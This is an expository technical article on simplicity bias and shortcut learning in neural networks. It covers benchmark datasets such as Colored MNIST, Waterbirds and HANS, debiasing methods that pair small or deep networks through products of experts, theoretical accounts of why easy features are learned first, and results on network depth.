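# Simplicity bias and the use of network depth and capacity to separate bias features from core features

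## Bias features, core features and the size of a network

Colored MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. Researchers derived it from MNIST, a standard set of grey-scale digits, to study how neural networks often rely on an easily learned property of their inputs that is correlated with the one they should learn. Some methods try to separate the two properties by having a small or shallow network learn one and a large or deep network learn the other.

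Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, paired ten colours with the ten digits. In their training sets of 60,000 images, 95% to 99.5% of the images show a digit in its paired colour, with slight random variation, and the rest show it in one of the other nine colours. The task is to name the digit, so shape is the core feature, an input property that defines the label and still predicts it when the setting changes. Colour is the bias feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Many writers call such a feature "spurious" or a "shortcut", terms that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat as largely synonymous. An image is bias-aligned if labelling it by colour alone gives the correct digit, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one. At 99% alignment, the training set has 59,400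 bias-aligned images and 600 bias-conflicting ones.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the network parameters that minimise the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ), with no correction for bias. The 600 conflicting images make up 1% of the terms in that average, so a rule based on colour alone already classifies 99% of the training images correctly. The same rule scores 10% on a test set where every pairing of digit and colour is equally common. The network that Nam and colleagues trained at 99% alignment scored 50.34% on such a test set, compared with 96.41% when they trained it on images without the correlation. The network trained with the correlation scored 44.83% on the conflicting test images alone, which means that it classified practically all the aligned ones correctly. It had learned something about shape, but it still misclassified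 more than half of the conflicting images.

Average accuracy over all test images can hide this kind of failure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, where a group is a combination of label and bias feature, such as green sevens. With ten colours, Colored MNIST has a hundred groups, and a test set of 10,000 images has about a hundred images for each. Papers on this version therefore usually report accuracy on the balanced test set or on its conflicting part. Worst-group accuracy is more common for datasets with four or six groups.

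Hermann and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Colour in Colored MNIST is slightly less predictive than shape but much more available. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. There is no agreed measure of "simple". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses only the feature in question. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use the complexity of the simplest network that can extract the feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use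 the length of the learned rule's description. A network learns a rule with a longer description only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added length.

### The other test beds

A second version of Colored MNIST is also in use, and its scores can't be compared with those above. As *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes it, this version has two classes (digits below five, and the rest) and two colours, red and green; the link between colour and label reverses at test time, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. So a network that reads every digit perfectly scores only about 75% against the noisy labels. In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still counted a two-class Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA among the widely used benchmarks.

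Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the ten-colour construction to small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind usually comes with its own image corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation. The object is the core feature and the corruption is the bias feature.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every training image but memorised those 56 without learning much from them, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

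CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs whose bias was not added deliberately. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the bias feature, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) is drawn from a collection of 70,000 face photographs. The label is age and the bias feature is gender, and nearly all the training images show young women or old men. *BiaSwap* (2021) reports 19,200 training images. At the 0.5% share of bias-conflicting examples used in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), 96 of those images would be bias-conflicting. Lee and colleagues test only on bias-conflicting faces, because half of a test set balanced across age and gender would be bias-aligned,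 and a fully biased classifier would get that half right.

MNLI is an example of the problem in text. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced this dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and a model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The relation between the two meanings defines the label, but simpler clues correlate with it. A word like "never" in the hypothesis tends to signal contradiction, and many shared words tend to signal implication.

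McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. They then wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis but implies it only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they trained on MNLI were almost always right when the overlap rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

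### What "small" can mean

Depth is the number of layers a network applies in sequence, and width is the number of units in a layer. Capacity is the range of functions the network can learn in practice. Researchers often approximate capacity by the parameter count, but a deeper network can have fewer parameters than a shallower one.

Which of two networks is smaller can depend on whether one counts layers or parameters. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights and m offsets. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 input values. A deep, narrow network with these inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 235,300 parameters in its first layer, 9 × 10,100 = 90,900 in the next nine and 1,010 in the last, for a total of 327,210. A shallow, wide network with the same inputs and outputs but one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 2,353,000 + 10,010 =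 2,363,010, about seven times as many. Even with only 139 hidden units, the shallow network would have more parameters than the deep one.

Published comparisons often change depth, width and parameter count at once. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) compares TinyBERT, a language model with 2 layers, a width of 128 and 4 million parameters, with BERT-base, which has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 110 million parameters. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

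The terms "small-capacity" and "shallow" are also used for two other restrictions, a small receptive field and limited training. The receptive field is the patch of the input that can affect a given internal unit, and a network with dozens of layers may still have a small one. Bahng and colleagues (2020) used such a network, BagNet, to capture colour and texture. Lee and colleagues describe it by its limited receptive field, while Nam and colleagues describe the same approach as using a "small-capacity model". Utama and colleagues (2020) called a model "shallow", but Sanh and colleagues point out that it had the same architecture as the main model and had been trained on only 2,000 examples from MNLI.

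### Decodability and products of experts

Researchers mostly use linear probes to find out which features a network represents internally. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method. Researchers freeze the network, record the activations h of one layer and train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict some property from them. The classifier's accuracy is the property's decodability. Hermann and Lampinen applied the method to colour, shape and texture, including features that the network had not been trained to predict.

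A feature can be highly decodable even if the network does not use it in its answers or never learned it. Alain and Bengio, for example, could decode digits from the random layers of an untrained network with as little as 2% error. A feature with low decodability may still be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract. A property can also become easier to decode in later layers, although they never contain more information about the input than earlier ones.

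The other recurring tool is the product of experts, which Hinton, in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed as a way to combine models: multiply their probability distributions, then rescale so that the result sums to one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to a classifier with output probabilities b that captures only the bias and a main classifier with output probabilities p:

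combined prediction = softmax(log p + log b), which is proportional to p × b, class by class.

Logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, are log probabilities up to a constant, so multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the logits.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The small model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B. Dividing each product by their sum gives 0.79 and 0.21. The difference in logits between A and B is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the small model and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for the main model. These add up to 1.35, which converts back to a probability of 0.79 for A.

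The small model stays fixed, and only the main model learns from the error of the combined prediction. If A is the right answer, the combined prediction is already mostly right, so the gradient on the main model's logit has a size of 0.21, compared with 0.70 if the main model trained alone. If B is right, the gradient grows from 0.30 to 0.79. Training therefore gives less weight to examples that the small model gets confidently right and more to those it gets confidently wrong.

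Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic reason for the formula. Bayes' rule yields this product if all classes are equally common and the bias feature is independent of the rest of the input given the label. Colored MNIST meets the independence condition by construction, because the colour of a 3 carries no information about how somebody wrote it, but ordinary text may not meet it.

### Two assignments and three claims

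Sanh and colleagues use a small model to capture the bias. They train TinyBERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, freeze it, and then train BERT-base in a product of experts with it. They assume that a model with limited capacity mostly learns to exploit the bias, which leaves BERT-base to account for the rest.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, use the deep model to capture the bias. They train a deep and a shallow branch together on images, in a variant of the product of experts that adds the two branches' internal features before a shared classifier. They expect the deep branch to learn the bias feature and the shallow branch the core feature because, they argue, depth favours features that take up fewer dimensions. The final model is a third network, of any desired depth, that learns from both branches. The paper itself mixes up the branches' roles in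 a passage that compares *DeNetDM* with another method, where it describes the shallow model as capturing the bias. Both groups report that their final model does better where the bias feature is misleading.

Discussions of either assignment tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a network of any size learns easy features earlier in training than hard ones. Nam and colleagues observed this order on Colored MNIST, where the loss on bias-conflicting images began to fall only after the loss on bias-aligned ones was close to zero. The claim is a reason to stop training early or use few examples, but it is not by itself a reason to remove layers.

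A small network that relies on a bias feature may still be able to represent the core feature. One can test this by training the network on data where the bias feature is useless and seeing whether it learns the core feature. The network of Nam and colleagues, which had three hidden layers of 100 units, reached 96.41% on uncorrelated data, so it could represent digit shape. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why its accuracy fell to 50.34%. The evidence is less clear for TinyBERT, which reached 67% on MNLI against 84% for BERT-base. The gap may reflect a real limit on capacity, but some of that 67% presumably comes from the bias features. On Hermann and Lampinen's definition of difficulty, every feature becomes unlearnable for a small enough network, but it is not yet known how small.

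The last claim is that small networks prefer easy features more than large ones do. This only makes sense if all the networks compared could represent both features, and testing it means changing the network's size while keeping the data the same. Hermann and colleagues did this with synthetic data, varying depth and width separately. Contrary to the claim, they found that deeper networks relied more on the more available feature.

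Using the small model to capture the bias can work even if both models have the same preference for the easy feature, provided that the small model is too limited to learn the core feature. Using the deep branch to capture the bias requires a shallow branch that can learn the core feature and a deep branch with a stronger preference for the easy feature. Both approaches could therefore succeed, on networks of different sizes and features of different difficulty. The order in which a network learns its features is compatible with either approach.

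## Why training finds the easy feature first

The Colored MNIST network of Nam and colleagues had enough capacity to avoid relying on colour, so its reliance on colour must come from how training used that capacity. A single network of fixed size usually learns the easy feature first, which then slows its learning of the harder one.

### Features that differ only in simplicity

Colour and shape differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a network prefers colour. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data from features that differ only in the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy. In their simplest feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. In a "k-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in k bands along the axis. A 5-slab feature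 needs four pieces and a 7-slab feature needs six.

One of the datasets has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each determines the label on its own. To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced the values of one or more features in the test examples with values from other, randomly chosen examples. The network depends on the replaced features if its outputs no longer separate the classes, and does not use them if its outputs stay the same.

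Randomising the linear feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features did not change their predictions and barely changed their logits. The pattern held when the simplest feature had five slabs and the others had seven, so the preference is not limited to linear features. It also held for a network with 2,000 hidden units when there were 249 slab features and one linear feature. These networks were able to learn the slab features, since the same architectures reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the linear feature was absent.

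Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour on images that stack a handwritten digit on a small photograph, pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet50, classified these images perfectly from the digit, and their predictions did not change when the photograph did. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

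In all these datasets the simple feature always predicts the label correctly, so a network that ignores the others makes no mistakes in training. In a further experiment, the linear feature took a value close to zero for 10% of the examples and carried no information about their labels, which limits any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. The other features, with seven slabs each, still determined the label completely. But networks with one or two hidden layers scored only 94% to 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was randomised. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they had evidently fitted most of the examples where the linear feature was uninformative in a way that did not generalise, much as the Waterbirds network memorised its 56 waterbirds on land.

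Two common remedies did not make networks any more sensitive to the slab features on these datasets. One was combining several independently trained networks, and the other was adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

Complete insensitivity to the harder feature is an extreme case, however, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions extend beyond the data they built. A network that used only colour would get every conflicting image in Colored MNIST wrong, but Nam and colleagues' network got nearly half of them right. When the training set contains conflicting examples, a network usually uses a mixture of both features.

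### A race between two features

The preference for easy features may partly originate before training. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, Hermann and Lampinen found that training can strengthen a network's reliance on task-relevant features that are already partly decodable from the untrained network, and weaken its reliance on features that are correlated or do not separate the classes. A plausible reason is that a network with random weights passes on some properties of the input almost intact. Training can use these properties immediately by adjusting the last layer, but it has to build detectors for the others.

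Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, describe the start of training with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and a bias feature that points to the right label in a share a of the examples and to the wrong label in the rest. The network's logit is the sum of a core part and a bias part, which have separate parameters. The strengths of the core and bias features, b_c and b_s, are how much a training step on one example changes the corresponding part of the logit for all the others.

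Before training, the logits are zero on average, so every example pushes the network towards its own label with the same average force of 1/2. For the core part, all these pushes agree. For the bias part they partly cancel, because the aligned examples strengthen the link between bias feature and label and the conflicting ones weaken it. What remains is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The two parts therefore start to grow at these speeds:

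core part: b_c / 2

bias part: b_s(2a − 1) / 2

The bias feature leads if b_s(2a − 1) > b_c.

Suppose the bias feature is twice as strong as the core feature, with b_s = 2 and b_c = 1. The condition becomes 2(2a − 1) > 1, which holds when a exceeds 0.75. At a = 0.95, the bias part starts at a speed of 0.9 and the core part at 0.5. For aligned examples the speeds add up to 1.4, so their loss falls quickly. For conflicting examples the bias part pushes toward the wrong label, so the net speed is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and their loss first rises above ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from random guessing. At a = 0.6, the bias part starts at only 0.2, and the loss falls for both groups from the beginning. A bias feature that is no stronger than the core feature can never lead, however high its correlation with the label.

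Fazla and Hashemi also allow the strengths to vary between examples. A conflicting example then starts off in the wrong direction only if its bias feature is strong enough compared with its core feature. For instance, the model may learn early to classify a waterbird in plain view against a faint patch of forest, but not one half hidden in dense forest.

The calculation applies only to a network of infinite width in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the influence of one example on another stays fixed throughout training. It describes only the first moments of training and assumes that separate parameters handle the two features. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the strengths as unknown quantities, so the condition cannot predict the outcome on a real dataset unless somebody finds a way to measure them. They do report the expected order in a realistic network. When they trained a ResNet50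 on Waterbirds and fed it the birds and the backgrounds separately, its response to land backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to landbirds.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) derives the same condition for a network with one hidden layer of finite width, using an earlier proof that such a network at first behaves almost like a linear model. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a bias vector and random noise. Early in training, the bias vector's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length and to the difference between the number of examples in which it appears with one class and the number in which it appears with the other. For two classes of equal size, the bias feature outgrows the core feature if its squared length times 2a − 1 exceeds the squared length of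 the core vector. Squared length takes the place of strength in Fazla and Hashemi's condition, so doubling a feature's magnitude quadruples its strength.

Fazla and Hashemi tested their condition on a linear model with two inputs and report that the behaviour changes where the condition predicts. But they used the strengths as the magnitudes of the inputs, and their theory would square those magnitudes. The test therefore supports the general pattern but not the exact threshold.

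Yang and colleagues conclude that, because the bias feature dominates the output so early, the output alone can separate most aligned examples from conflicting ones within the first few epochs (passes through the training data). On a Colored MNIST dataset, the output of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, depended almost entirely on colour until the second epoch, and the groups formed separate clusters. Their method, SPARE, therefore clusters the examples by the network's early output and then samples more often from the small clusters.

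Their second theorem concerns a slightly later stage, when the initial, nearly linear model has converged. Each feature's influence then depends on how much the feature varies relative to its magnitude. If this noise-to-signal ratio is R_s for the bias feature and R_c for the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × R_s/R_c to the output on an aligned example. If the labels are +1 and −1 and R_s is a tenth of R_c, that is at most about 0.14. Colour in Colored MNIST has a very low noise-to-signal ratio because every green digit is nearly the same green, whereas people write the digit 7 in many ways.

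### Why the core feature slows down

The easy feature's head start matters because the network learns both features from the same errors, so learning the core feature slows as the easy feature reduces those errors. In the two-feature model, an example whose logit favours the right label by a margin m has a weight of 1/(1 + eᵐ) in the gradient. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. An image of a 3 in its usual colour shows both shape and colour, but once colour alone yields a confident and correct answer, the image produces hardly any error and so contributes little to learning the shape.

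The formulas of Fazla and Hashemi show this effect from the start. The growth of the core part slows at an initial rate of about

(1/8) × [b_c² + b_c b_s(2a − 1)²].

The term b_c² comes from the core feature's own progress, which would reduce the error in any case, and the other term comes from the bias feature. With b_s = 2, b_c = 1 and a = 0.95, the terms are 1 and 1.62, so the bias feature causes about 62% of the slowdown.

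Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate the size of this slowdown when the network has learned the bias feature as well as possible before learning anything about the core feature. The best prediction from the bias feature alone assigns probability a to the label that feature indicates, which is a logit of ln(a/(1 − a)), or 2.20 at a = 0.9. Each aligned example (90% of the data) then contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1, and each conflicting example (10%) contributes 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 if there were no correlation. The gradient for learning the core feature is therefore 36% of what it would otherwise be, and in general the fraction is 4a(1 − a).

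The table combines this factor with the starting speeds for b_s = 2 and b_c = 1.

| Share of aligned examples (a) | Starting speed of the bias part | Starting speed of the core part | Net starting speed for conflicting examples | Core gradient left once the bias feature is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 36% |
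| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 4% |

Half of the remaining gradient comes from the conflicting examples, however few they are. At a = 0.99, the conflicting 1% of the data supplies as much gradient as the other 99%. In a small dataset, the network may fail to learn the core feature because it can memorise a few dozen conflicting examples individually. Their errors then disappear too, leaving little gradient from which to learn the core feature.

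Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) made a related proposal and called the phenomenon "gradient starvation". In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) consider the proposal's conditions hard to interpret.

### Delay, persistence and overlap

Qiu and colleagues also measured the delay on data in which they could set the difficulty of both features. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the bias feature is the product of four others. Longer products of this kind, called parities, are much harder to learn because getting only some of the factors right does not help a network predict the product. At the start of training, the useful part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for every number added to the product, where n is the length of the string. It is therefore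 larger for a product of four than for a product of ten by a factor on the order of n³. The correlation appears in their formula as a − 1/2, which is half of 2a − 1, so the starting condition again has the same form.

Qiu and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples and counted the epochs until it had practically learned the core feature. Simpler bias features delayed learning more, but even a bias feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Raising the correlation had little effect up to a certain level, then sharply increased training time. They think such a threshold may exist partly because the bias feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation.

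With unlimited new data, though, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the bias feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. When the researchers limited the number of examples, the slower learning led to lower accuracy.

The bias feature persisted after the network learned the core feature. At high correlations, a linear probe could still read the bias feature from the last hidden layer after long training, even with regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. At a correlation of about 0.6, it faded. Units that had learned the bias feature mostly kept to it, while other units gradually learned the core feature. On image data, too, few units in the last layer mattered for both features. This separation is relevant to methods that retrain only the last layer, because a network can retain the core feature even when its answers are biased.

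The two-feature model explains why the bias feature persists. If the core feature contributes a margin of g to every example, the bias contribution that minimises the average loss at a = 0.9 is 2.20 when g is 0 and still 1.12 when g is 4. At g = 4, a conflicting example has a margin of 4 − 1.12 = 2.88, so the network classifies it correctly but with less confidence than an aligned one. As long as predictions from the core feature are less than completely confident, the bias feature lowers the average training loss, so minimising that loss does not remove it.

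Another result from Qiu and colleagues qualifies the idea that easy features come first. They tested "staircase" features, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term makes the next one easier to find. They consider staircases closer to real data than parities, which have no intermediate steps. The network learned the bias and core features at the same time, each from its simplest terms upwards, and did not go through an early phase of relying on the bias feature alone.

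This matters for any method that uses an early snapshot of a network to find the conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues tested SPARE and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the examples an early-stopped network gets wrong. Both methods identified the conflicting examples well in the parity data. On staircases, and on stacked images with a harder bias feature, the overlap between the selected examples and the true conflicting examples (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one) stayed below 0.5, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The clean separation that Yang and colleagues prove therefore requires a bias feature considerably stronger than the core feature. The standard benchmarks meet this condition, but other datasets may not.

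### Proofs for two-layer networks

The calculations so far cover the start of training or assume that the two features have separate parameters. Several theorems describe what a network with one hidden layer, often called a two-layer network, has learned by the end of training, without assuming separate parameters.

Shah and colleagues' theorem covers data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and only noise in the remaining inputs. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. This happens even if the two classes lie much closer together on the linear feature, which makes a classifier that relies on it fragile. The proof assumes a particular scale for the initial weights, at least on the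 order of d² examples, and that only the first layer is trained.

Morwani and colleagues allow a much wider range of data. They require only that the features be independent of one another given the label and that exactly one be linearly separable. They prove that the trained network's output depends only on that feature, however many others could also classify the data perfectly. Their proof assumes infinitely many hidden units, training that converges, and gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. But it covers networks whose hidden units change substantially during training, as they do in practice, whereas in Fazla and Hashemi's model they barely change. Morwani and colleagues also report that networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, depended on only a few directions in the input.

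Both theorems require a simple feature that always predicts the label correctly. A bias feature with conflicting examples does not, so the theorems describe the limit in which a reaches 1.

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop the requirement of a linearly separable feature and consider networks that start with very small weights. At first the hidden units barely influence one another, and each turns towards an input direction that correlates strongly with the labels. Units that reach the best of these directions grow exponentially faster than the rest, so a few directions soon determine the output. These directions depend on the data, not on the number of units. A wider network is more likely to learn all of them, but it does not learn additional ones.

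This part of the theory holds for nearly arbitrary data. To analyze training to its end, Tsoy and Konstantinov had to restrict the data to four symmetric clusters, where opposite clusters share a label and no straight line separates the classes. They also had to assume, based on simulations, that a network with only four hidden units converges in a certain way. Under that assumption, any sufficiently wide network keeps only the four directions it found early in training and loses everything else, including whatever its random initial weights represented.

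They looked for this loss in a ResNet-18, a much deeper network, trained on images that pair each of ten digits with one of ten kinds of photograph. At intervals during training, they used a linear probe on the last layer to identify the kind of photograph in images with random pairings. The probe's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone, while the digit could still be decoded with about 99% accuracy. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy for the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points, but only when the probe had a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady, but the probe needed much larger weights. The information about the photograph had therefore become weaker in the network's activations but had not disappeared.

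### How the amount of data shifts the preference

The number of training examples changes the balance even if the share of conflicting ones stays the same. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating learning as compression. Describing a set of N labels by means of a rule costs

length of the rule + N × average number of bits per label that the rule leaves open.

On this account, a network settles on the rule with the lowest total of bits needed to describe the rule and bits of uncertainty left in the labels. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a shape rule takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shape rule needs 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it has the lower total beyond 5,000 examples.

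To test the idea, they added a third feature to a two-class Colored MNIST, a pattern of pixels along the right edge of the image. This watermark, drawn from a set of random patterns, showed which of several environments (sources of data with different correlations) the image belonged to. They estimated the length of each rule by training networks on data where only that feature predicted the label. A rule counted as short if a network needed few examples to learn it. From these estimates, they calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch rules and compared it with the size at which trained networks did. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

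When colour was less reliable, the networks switched from colour to digit shape with less data, as the formula implies. Once the dataset was large enough to justify memorising the watermarks, they switched from shape to watermarks, which predicted the training labels even better but would be useless in a new environment. The networks therefore relied mainly on shape, the core feature, at intermediate dataset sizes, with colour dominating at smaller sizes and watermarks at larger ones.

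The account would also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues used a feature with 95% accuracy when perfect ones were available. Their noisy linear feature gives no information about the label for 10% of the examples, which leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty per example. It therefore takes ten examples to offset each additional bit in the description of a slab rule. A dataset large enough for a network to learn the slabs on their own could still be too small to offset their longer description when the linear feature is also available. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the experiment with more data.

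The theory of Marty and colleagues predicts abrupt switches between features, but real networks switched gradually and used both features during the transition. The theory also compares only rules that each use a single kind of feature. It estimates a rule's length from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so it predicts which feature a network will use but doesn't explain why shape takes more examples than colour.

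### How the activation function shifts the preference

One reason for the difference is the architecture. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation function, the operation each unit applies to its summed inputs. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with functions fitted to the task. An inner loop trained a network with a given activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve the network's accuracy on validation data. The function consisted of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points, so it could take almost any form.

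Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combine a digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training set, both parts indicated the label. A fully connected network with ReLUs used only the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers then fitted one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Each shifted the network's reliance towards the intended part, although the training images and procedure were the same. The preference for the digit therefore depends on how well each feature suits the architecture, and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent.

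The experiment does not provide a remedy for bias. To fit the activation function, Teney and colleagues used validation images in which only the desired part predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which feature was core. Even then, the network was less accurate on photographs than one trained on data where only the photograph was informative. With long enough training, it also drifted back to relying mainly on the digit, as one would expect if the easy feature keeps reducing the loss. A different activation function changes how quickly the network learns each feature, but learning either one still reduces many of the same errors.

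ReLUs are also a good choice for ordinary image classification. When Teney and colleagues started from a ReLU and optimised it for standard image datasets, they got a function very close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant, and gained little accuracy. A preference for simple functions seems to help here as long as the simple features are the right ones.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found a similar dependence on the task in CLIP, a family of large models trained on images and their captions. They strengthened simplicity bias by smoothing the activation functions in some models and rescaling the internal signals in others. They measured this bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. In one ResNet-based model, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.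 After further training on specific tasks, models with a stronger bias tended to do better on images from a new setting, while those with a weaker bias tended to do better on images altered to mislead them. However, a preference for coarse patterns is not always a preference for bias features. In Waterbirds the background is the coarser pattern, but in Corrupted CIFAR-10 a bias feature such as snow consists largely of fine detail.

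## How depth changes what a network can learn and what it prefers

Adding layers affects how a network uses complex features in two ways. A deeper network can represent some functions that a shallow one could match only with an enormous number of units. Depth also changes how fast the network learns each feature, often increasing the advantage of features that were already easier to learn.

### Functions that need depth

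The standard example of a function that needs depth is a sawtooth. Let T be a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as the input goes on to 1. Two ReLUs compute it on this interval:

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2).

Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives a function with two peaks, because the first copy's output covers the whole interval twice, once rising and once falling. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies need ten hidden layers of two units each and produce a graph with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

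A network with one hidden layer can only add up the outputs of its units. Along a line, each ReLU adds at most one kink, and a function with 1,024 linear pieces has 1,023 kinks, so the shallow network needs at least 1,023 units to match the deep network's 20. To match twenty copies, which use 40 units, it needs more than a million.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. The proof counts how often a network's output crosses the value 1/2. The upper bound on that count has the number of layers in the exponent and the number of units only in the base.

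If the label is positive wherever the ten-copy sawtooth exceeds 1/2, the classes alternate in 1,025 bands. This is the slab feature of Shah and colleagues with 1,025 slabs instead of five or seven. It is extremely complex by their measure, which counts straight pieces, but a deep network can represent it with 20 hidden units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes an earlier classification result by Telgarsky in which deep networks make no errors, while the error of shallow networks stays above a constant unless they have exponentially many units.

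The sawtooth is an artificial function. With ten copies, its slope is 1,024, so a tiny change in the input can reverse the label. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, also found an exponential gap in required size between two-layer and three-layer networks for much less steep functions of many inputs. But Telgarsky proved that a network of limited size, however deep, gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong on most random labellings of a large enough set of points. Depth reduces the network size needed for particular functions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the sawtooth theorem as applying only to "some explicit functions".

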